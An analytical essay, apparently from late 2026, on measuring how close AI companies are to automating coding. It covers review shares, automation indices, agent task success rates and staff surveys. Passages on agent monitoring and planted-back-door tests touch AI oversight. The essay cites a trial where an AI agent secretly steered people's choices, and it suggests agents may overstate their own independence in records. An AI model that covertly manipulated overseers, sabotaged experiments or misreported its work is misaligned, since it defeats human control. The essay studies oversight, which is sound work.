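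GitHub also reports that Copilot does more than one in five code reviews on the platform. This is a share of reviews, not of pull requests. If people review 80 changes and Copilot also reviews 20 of them, Copilot has done 20 of the 100 reviews, but a person has reviewed every change. Copilot's share would be the same if it had instead reviewed 20 other changes that no person reviewed. Changes that get no review don't affect the share.

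Even code reviewed by a person may have been reviewed with AI's help. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of respondents in a developer study used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review, while between 13% and 23% let AI generate review comments on its own. A person who approves a change after reading an AI's summary has reviewed it in some sense, but may have missed whatever the AI missed.

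### Why dropping human sign-off could be a good sign

The share of changes that merge on AI review alone is more promising, because a company that stops requiring a person's approval takes a risk. If the AI reviewer misses a fault, no colleague gets a chance to catch it before it reaches customers or ruins an experiment. A company has reason to accept that risk only if it trusts the AI's output, whereas it can let AI write all its code with very little trust as long as people still read every line.

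AI-only review is also closer to what an automated coder must be able to do. A company that has merged important code on AI review alone for a year, without more faults than before, has already carried out part of the test. It has evidence of what happens when engineers stop reading the code, which a company whose engineers still read everything lacks.

Review also takes time, which the share of code written by AI doesn't measure. If AI writes 90% of a team's code and the team no longer has to review it, the team gets faster but the share stays at 90%.

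### Why people might stop reviewing anyway

A company that weighs the costs will stop reviewing a given kind of code when:

hours of human review per extra fault caught × value of an hour > cost of a missed fault

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 changes contain a fault and the AI reviewer catches 60 of them. People then spend half an hour reviewing each change and find 20 of the remaining 40. That is 500 hours of work, or 25 hours for each extra fault found. The human review is a waste of time for a page of internal charts, where a fault takes two hours to fix, but well worth it for training code, where a fault could ruin weeks of computing.

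If a better AI reviewer catches 90 of the 100 faults and people find five of the remaining ten, people spend 100 hours for each extra fault they find. The company can then sensibly let AI alone review much more of its code. A forecaster would want the AI-only share to reveal this kind of change.

However, the share can also rise when the AI has not improved. If unreviewed changes pile up and an hour of an engineer's time becomes twice as valuable, some code is no longer worth having a person review. The share also depends on the mix of code. A company might have people review all 100 changes to its training code and none of the 100 changes to its charts, for an AI-only share of 50%. If it starts making 900 changes to its charts, the share rises to 90%, although people still review all the training code.

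Few companies are likely to know how many faults only their human reviewers catch, so they rely on impressions, which may be too favourable. Osmani warns that AI models have broadly correlated blind spots, especially when they belong to the same family, so an AI reviewer may confidently approve a mistake made by the AI that wrote the code. He also describes an engineer who ran four AI review tools on 146 pull requests. Of the 617 places the tools flagged, 93.4% were flagged by only one tool. Some of those flags may have been false alarms, but the result suggests that a single AI reviewer misses many problems.

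Rules can have the opposite effect and keep human sign-off in place after it has stopped being useful. A company that supplies software to banks might have contracts that require a person to sign off on every change. The share of its changes reviewed only by AI would then stay at zero, however good its AI became.

People may also approve changes without reading them. Someone who approves 30 changes in ten minutes counts as the reviewer of all 30, so the records show full human review when hardly any has taken place. Bodkin and colleagues propose testing for this directly by having independent auditors ask the people responsible for a piece of AI research how it works, without letting them use AI to answer.

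The AI-only share therefore depends on what the AI can do, how far the company trusts it and what rules the company follows. A forecaster who sees the share rise has to find out which of these has changed.

### A company told to double its output

The most detailed evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

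| Share of changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that includes a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

These figures only set limits on the share of code changes reviewed by AI alone. After the change, 32% of code changes had no human review and 16% had no AI review, so AI alone reviewed between 16% and 32%. Before, 11% had no human review, so AI alone reviewed at most 11%. The AI-only share therefore rose by between 5 and 32 percentage points.

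The total amount of code that people reviewed did not fall, because the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold. If the percentages apply to the same periods, then for every 100 pull requests before and 310 after, the number people reviewed rose from 89 to about 211, and the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99. The company had only 1.5 times as many reviewers to handle the extra work.

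Pressure to merge changes quickly seems to explain much of the shift. Waiting times grew through 2025 as changes piled up, and the slowest tenth came to take at least about 66 hours from start to finish. Waiting times then fell, but mainly because more changes bypassed careful human review. Among changes that a person commented on, the slowest tenth still took at least 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the volume of changes rose. Late in the study, the company began approving some changes automatically. The target also counted merged changes, which gave engineers a reason to avoid waiting for a reviewer.

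Nothing obvious went wrong. The share of changes that undid an earlier one fell slightly, and people who submitted AI-written changes did not do a disproportionate amount of bug fixing afterwards. The AI reviewer may have been good enough, or the human approvals it replaced may not have caught much. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss outages and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain, so the study rules out a sudden collapse in quality but not a gradual decline.

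The company was still far from having an automated coder. Output per active developer roughly doubled, but He and colleagues' main estimate of the gain from AI is 1.46x, based on comparing each developer's output before and after adopting AI, relative to coworkers in the same months. The gain is probably smaller at most companies, because this one was keen on AI and didn't limit how much its developers could use it. So a company can let AI write 90% of its changes, and merge a third without human review, while its speedup remains far below the 20x that Kokotajlo expects when an automated coder arrives.

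### Unreviewed changes in public code

Public repositories give very different answers to how often people review AI's work.

| Source | Changes counted | Share without human review |
|---|---|---|
| Bodkin and colleagues | merged changes to prominent AI projects, with no detected use of AI | about 20% |
| Bodkin and colleagues | merged changes from accounts that submit them in bulk | 60% to over 70% |
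| *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* | 33,596 changes by AI agents in popular projects | 61%, with no recorded AI review either |
| Amplifying | 230 merged changes by AI agents | 44% |

Bodkin and colleagues found that people reviewed changes made with AI somewhat less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when they gave each contributor equal weight, so a few prolific contributors probably account for it. The researchers chose the bulk accounts in the table because each merged at least 300 changes in a quarter. Many of these accounts probably use AI, but people were reviewing only about half of their changes even in early 2024, before coding agents were common.

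Human reviewers also left fewer comments per line. By June 2026, they were leaving 36% as many on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on other changes. Wordier code could explain part of the fall, but the fall is consistent with the growth in silent approvals that He and colleagues observed.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) includes changes that never merged, and it notes that a maintainer may inspect a change without leaving a record. The figure from Amplifying's *Autonomy* covers only merged changes, but it is weak evidence. It is based on 230 changes, so chance could move it by about six percentage points either way. Amplifying also describes its index as a preview. The share that people reviewed ranged from 33% for Claude Code to 88% for Cursor, another coding tool, and some of those rates may be based on only a dozen or so changes.

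Lack of review in public projects is a poor sign of trust. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), most changes made by people working with AI closed without an explicit review, and changes from contributors with little ownership of the code got less scrutiny than those from core members. A project that chose carefully whom to trust would presumably do the reverse. Osmani cites figures from Faros, a company that sells tools for measuring software teams, which show 31.3% more pull requests merging without any review as teams adopted AI heavily. He points out that this happened because reviewers couldn't keep up, not because anyone decided to stop reviewing.

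When people do review AI-written code, the review can take more work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. It also describes research showing that the people involved often steer the agent rather than check its code independently. A programmer who tells an agent to try again may therefore appear in the record as a reviewer.

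### What AI companies say about their own code

OpenAI's *Harness engineering*, which describes how one of the company's teams works, contains the clearest statement about AI-only review: "Humans may review pull requests, but aren't required to." Agents do almost all of the team's reviewing. The coding agent checks its own changes, requests reviews from other agents and revises until they approve. This shows that a leading AI company trusts the arrangement for at least one project, but not that it would trust it with the code that trains its models.

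An AI reviewer automatically checks every pull request at OpenAI. OpenAI trained it to raise fewer false alarms, accepting that it would miss slightly more faults, because engineers bypass a slow or noisy tool. That is a sensible choice for a tool that assists people, but riskier if nobody else reads the code.

Anthropic also has an automated copy of Claude read proposed changes before they can be merged. Osmani reports that the company's review tool raised the share of its pull requests that got a substantive review from 16% to 54%. Where human review was mostly a quick glance, replacing it with AI may improve the checking and doesn't require much trust in the AI.

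Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that people now read less code. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code any more. They also describe Boris Cherny's scale of AI adoption, on which he placed Anthropic at a stage where automated reviews check the code and people step in only for exceptions. These accounts are more relevant to the automated coder than any figure from a public repository, but they are remarks by individuals, and neither includes the share of changes merged without human review.

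### Handing off work, review and decisions

Pistillo and colleagues of Apollo Research divide the handoff of AI research to AI agents into three parts:

- Work, such as writing research code and preparing training data.
- Review, which includes checking the quality of agents' work and watching for harmful behaviour.
- Decisions, such as which experiments to run and whether to release a model.

They think the leading companies have nearly finished handing off the work to AI and are quickly handing off review, while people still make the main decisions.

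The AI-written share covers only the writing of code, while the AI-only share also covers some of the checking. The AI-only share would therefore be the better sign of an automated coder if companies reported it separately for each kind of code and explained why people had stopped reviewing. The plain AI-reviewed share is worse than either, because it can reach 100% without people doing any less of the work.

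Pistillo and colleagues publish extremely low figures for human review, but these concern the monitoring of agents, not code review. AI monitors search records of agents' sessions for signs of harmful behaviour, such as an attempt to sabotage an experiment, and pass some sessions to people for review. Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's reports that monitors passed on only 0.001–0.01% of agents' coding sessions inside the company.

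The paper's estimate for Anthropic starts from about 100,000 flagged records a week. Anthropic's monitors flag one or two in every thousand records, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week. People review about 50 of them, or at most 0.0001%. The estimate covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

Neither percentage includes engineers' reviews of the code that agents submit for merging, and many sessions never produce merged code. A company's engineers could read every line before it merged, and by this measure people would still be reviewing less than 0.01% of what its agents do.

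## Which measures come closer to the milestone?

A company has an automated coder when it could do without its programmers, so a useful measure must show how much the company still depends on them. Counts of code show this only indirectly. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures about whole tasks, and outside researchers have proposed several other measures.

### The work that Claude leads

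Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's research and development is done by AI. The index uses a six-level scale that Epoch AI proposed in June. The examples in the table concern a training program that runs too slowly.

| Level | What AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
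| AL0, not used | Nothing | An engineer finds and fixes the problem alone |
| AL1, marginal | Helps occasionally, without changing how people work | The engineer asks AI to look up a command |
| AL2, assists | Speeds up parts of the task, while people drive the work and review everything | AI explains what a confusing function does |
| AL3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close human direction | The engineer finds the slow part and AI rewrites it |
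| AL4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request, while people supervise, correct and approve | The engineer asks for a faster program and checks the result |
| AL5, autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | AI notices the problem, fixes it and puts the new version into use |

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages, and had its own models rate the work. In August 2026 Claude led 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above. Subtracting the 26% that Claude led leaves at least 64% at AL3, where people still direct the work closely. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude is "not operating fully autonomously for any measured subset" of the work.

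The scale measures independence, but coding can be at AL4 whether or not the company still needs programmers. A programmer may have to correct the AI along the way, or a researcher may ask for a program and approve the result without any programmer taking part. An automated coder could exist while most coding was at AL4, because researchers would supervise human coders and approve their work too.

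The index also covers much more than coding. Suppose coding is 40% of a company's work. If AI led all the coding and nothing else, the index would be only 40%, even though the company might have an automated coder. If AI led 60% of the work but only three quarters of the coding, the index would be 60%, but the company would still need programmers.

The index also does not show how important the AI-led tasks are. According to the website Globaia's summary of METR's assessment of Anthropic, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

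The raters were AI models, so they may have overstated AI's role in the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges this risk, and that companies have no standard method for such measurements. If the raters mistook 15% of AL3 work for AL4, the true share in August would have been about 15%, not 26%. But a constant error of that size cannot explain the rise. If half the work was at AL3 in February, the same error would have produced a share of at least 7.5%, but the reported share was under 1%.

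An error that grew over time would be harder to detect. By August, agents were probably writing more of the records themselves, and they may have described their work as more independent than it was. Anthropic could test for this by having people rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing the models' ratings.

If the share of work that Claude leads follows an S-shaped curve through the two figures, it will reach 90% by early 2027. This forecast is weak because it relies on only two points and the remaining tasks may be much harder. The share can also jump after a modest improvement. When a quarter of the work moves from AL3 to AL4, the average level rises by only a quarter of a step.

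### Agent-workdays measure effort

OpenAI measures how long its agents run in agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of continuous running by one agent. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, usage at OpenAI rose from 0.5 to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day. By mid-October, more than two thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once.

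Agent-workdays measure how long agents work rather than what they accomplish. An agent that makes no progress in eight hours counts as much as one that finishes a valuable program in that time. Better agents can even lower the figure, because they need fewer attempts per finished task. An agent that takes three hours per attempt and succeeds in a quarter of its attempts runs for an average of 12 hours per finished task. If it succeeded in half of them, it would run for six.

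One large project can also distort the figure. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question in mathematics. If all of them ran throughout, that is 110,000 eight-hour agent-workdays. In an organisation of 1,000 researchers who work 20 days a month, this project would add an average of 5.5 agent-workdays per researcher per working day that month.

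The number of agents is no better a measure. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time. The superhuman coder milestone requires 30 agents for every research engineer, so 30,000 would be enough for a company with 1,000 research engineers, if the agents used no more than 5% of its compute. Anthropic may already have enough agents to meet that part of the definition, but the agents still lack the required skill.

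### Tasks that agents finish alone

OpenAI also records whether agents finish the tasks that researchers give them and whether people have to help, which is a closer measure of autonomy. In November, it reported that the share of tasks agents finished alone rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

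The September report instead said that people had intervened in over half of the *successful* four-to-eight-hour tasks. Leaving out the failures can make agents seem less dependent on people than they are. Suppose agents finish 35 of 100 tasks alone, finish another 35 with help, and fail at the remaining 30. People intervened in half of the successful tasks, but the company needed them for 65 of the 100.

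The kind of task matters as much as its length. Agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 72% of technical questions. Their success rate was only 35% for launching training runs, 29% for building training and evaluation environments, and 25% for writing code for inference and serving, the systems that run finished models. An average over all tasks would have hidden the 25%, which is strong evidence that OpenAI did not have an automated coder in October, because an automated coder has to handle every essential coding task.

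OpenAI cautions that the mix of tasks may have changed, because staff may delegate different work as the models improve. If researchers give a better model harder jobs, its success rate could stay the same. The September report's method also has two weaknesses: an AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Those tasks were probably messier than average, so leaving them out would make the success rates too high. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

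Agents could replace programmers while still needing some human intervention, since human coders also ask what a researcher meant or get help from a colleague. A useful threshold would be the rate at which human coders need help from people outside their team. OpenAI would have to measure that rate separately and record whether each person who helped an agent was a researcher or a programmer.

### What would researchers give up to keep AI?

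OpenAI's staff survey comes closest to the wording of the milestone. The company asked 101 members of its research organisation how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40%. When a separate question asked the same about their team's compute, the median was 30%.

The test for an automated coder is whether a company would give up *all* its coders. In a team of four coders and six researchers, losing 40% of the team could mean losing every coder, but respondents may have imagined losing the least productive people in any role. They could also assume that the remaining 60% would keep using AI, whereas an automated coder has to do the coding without human coders.

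The survey would also be a poor way to detect the arrival of an automated coder. If a team's output is proportional to its headcount, the median answer implies that six people with AI do as much as ten without it, so each is about 1.7 times as productive. At the milestone, Kokotajlo expects coding to go 20 times as fast. A team that spends 40–50% of its time on coding would then save 38–48% of its time if its list of jobs stayed the same, and should be willing to give up the same share of its people. The median answer from OpenAI's staff, 40%, is already in that range, although the company's agents still fail at most serving code.

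A survey would do better to ask respondents whether they would rather lose all the people who write code or all the AIs that do. Their answers would still be guesses, but they would be about the choice that matters for the milestone.

OpenAI's staff also told the company that people had contributed most of the key ideas behind its GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra models. This matters for automating research as a whole, but an automated coder doesn't need to have research ideas. The staff's view that AI is worse than they are at judging code quality is more relevant to automating coding.

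### A list of everything the job involves

OpenAI's breakdown by type of task uses Epoch AI's proposed task list, which divides AI research into more than sixty tasks across six phases: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running training and evaluations, analysing results, and communicating them. Epoch split a task when AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times.

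The list helps forecasters see which tasks a trend leaves out. Epoch notes, for example, that training a small copy of GPT-2, a 2019 model, is very different from coordinating five projects with a million lines of code and no clear test of success. A rising score on the first kind of task is weak evidence of progress on the second. A forecaster could mark which tasks on the list a benchmark covers and look for evidence about the others.

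For an automated coder, the lowest score on any coding task matters more than the average. If AI is at AL5 on nine essential coding tasks and AL2 on a tenth, its average is 4.7, but the company still needs programmers for the tenth. If AI is at AL4 on all ten, its average is 4.0, but researchers might be able to supervise all of them.

Epoch calls its own ratings "quite subjective". The list also describes how people work today. AIs may not need to write each other memos, for example, so some tasks could disappear before anyone automates them. And if AIs find a way of doing research that doesn't resemble the human one, the list would not cover it.

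OpenAI has used the list to sort the text its agents produce. In January, most of that text was code for research and infrastructure. By August, technical help and monitoring had grown noticeably, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction. That fraction is weak evidence of who does the planning, because a decision to cancel a project with thousands of lines of code can be written in one sentence.

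### Time, staff and money

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics. Most concern oversight or research as a whole, but four are relevant to coding milestones.

| Metric | If coding were nearly automated | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | Hours spent writing and debugging code would be close to zero | Hours spent checking AI's code might have replaced them |
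| Number of researchers and engineers | The company could stop replacing programmers who leave | It might hire more people because each one now achieves more |
| How the company divides its compute | A small share would be enough to run coding agents | Agents may mix coding with other work |
| Capital's share of research spending | Spending would shift from salaries to compute | The share also rises when the company buys more chips for training |

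Of the four, time allocation is probably the most informative. Suppose a researcher who used to code for 20 hours a week now codes for two, but spends the other 18 explaining tasks to agents and correcting their work. AI has changed her job without freeing any of her time. With an automated coder, she would spend about as long directing AIs as she would directing human coders. Chan and Padarath rate this metric as harder to collect than the other three, and suggest that outside groups could build the time-tracking software.

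OpenAI already has some indirect evidence of this kind. Researchers post fewer requests in one of its main technical support channels, and a team has stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments because attendance fell. Engineers used to answer those questions, so AI has taken over part of their job.

The division of compute would show whether the agents stay within the automated coder's 5% compute limit, a limit the other measures don't account for. Companies may be reluctant to let anyone check such figures. According to Pistillo and colleagues, a planned check of how much compute went to safety was dropped partway through METR's assessment of Anthropic.

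Capital's share is easier to calculate but harder to interpret. A company that spends $1 billion on research staff and $9 billion on compute has a capital share of 90%. If AI lets it halve the staff budget, the share rises to about 95%, but the share rises just as much if the company keeps all its staff and doubles its compute. In their September paper, Chan, Winter and colleagues call for data that divide spending among people, compute for experiments, and compute for running AIs that do research work. Such data would separate the two cases, because only the third kind of spending replaces programmers.

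### Planting faults to test the reviewers

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research think that code shares and agent-workdays have reached their limits or soon will. They want companies to disclose how far they have handed review and decisions to AI. Their proposals include automation levels for each type of task, the amount of compute that agents may spend on experiments without approval, and a list of decisions that only people may make.

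Most of these disclosures concern control over research, which a company could leave to humans long after it had an automated coder. The most useful one for the coding milestone comes from a test in which someone plants faults, such as a code change with a hidden back door, and counts how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. If a company also recorded whether an AI monitor or a human caught each fault, it would learn how much its human reviewers add.

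Other fields use such tests. Airport security officers in the United States see fictitious weapons on their X-ray screens, and clinical laboratories receive samples whose results the examiners already know. Apollo has planted faults to test AI reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI, but no one has published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind them. Such a test would probably overstate how well people review, because they look harder when they suspect a test.

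The same approach could show whether human approval is a meaningful check. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent was secretly promoting. If supervisors at an AI company are as easily influenced, a task at AL4 may depend on people less than its rating suggests.

### New data may not settle the argument

Better measures won't necessarily make forecasters agree. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, people with strong views fell into two main groups. One expected rapid progress towards highly automated research, and the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not resolve this disagreement, because the groups make different assumptions about how AI research works.

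The rise in Claude's AI-led work from under 1% to 26% fits both a forecast of rapid automation and a forecast of a plateau. AI could be on course to take over the rest of the work soon, or it could have taken over the easiest quarter. A rise to 40% next year would also fit both forecasts.

The workshop report still concludes that better data would be valuable, and the data will be more useful if forecasters make predictions in advance. The two groups probably disagree about how soon agents will write most inference and serving code without help. If one side expects the success rate to pass 80% within a year and the other expects it to stay below 50%, the result will count against at least one of them. That would be more informative than another rise in the share of code written by AI, though it wouldn't refute a whole theory of AI progress.

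### Reading three indicators together

Suppose a company reports that AI writes 95% of its merged code, that people intervened in half of the successful agent tasks, and that its research staff is growing.

The 95% figure shows that AI can write code the company accepts. It doesn't show which coding milestones the company has reached, because the share could be this high years before the company reaches some of them.

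The intervention rate is more informative about dependence on people than about speed. Suppose 100 successful tasks would each have taken a person six hours, 600 hours in all. If each of the 50 interventions takes half an hour, people spend 25 hours and the coding goes 24 times as fast. If each takes three hours, people spend 150 hours and it goes only four times as fast. This calculation leaves out failed tasks and the time spent writing instructions. The company could therefore have a coding uplift above 20x and still be unable to lay off its programmers. If each task has an even chance of needing help, a project of ten such tasks would be finished without help only about once in a thousand attempts.

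Growing headcount is weak evidence that a company hasn't reached the milestone, because even a company with an automated coder might keep hiring programmers, and it would have good reason to hire researchers. The mix of roles matters more than the total, so a rapid increase in software engineers would be stronger evidence than an increase in researchers.

| Milestone | What the pattern suggests |
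|---|---|
| AI progress going twice as fast | Compatible, since people can work much faster with AI that needs help |
| Automated coder | Counts against it, unless researchers rather than programmers provide the help |
| Superhuman coder | Counts strongly against it, because such an AI could do any coding task the best engineer can |
| Parity in AI research | Counts against it, because the AIs would have to manage without researchers too |
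| Supremacy in AI research | Almost rules it out, since the company is hiring people who would slow it down |
| Complete handoff to AI | Rules it out if the interventions are necessary, because no human direction or review would remain |

The company could narrow this down most by publishing who intervened and why. If 45 of the 50 interventions came from researchers clarifying what an experiment was meant to test, an automated coder could be close or already exist, because human coders would have needed much the same help. If 45 came from programmers repairing faults that the agents could not find, the company would still need those programmers, even if next year's code share were 99%.
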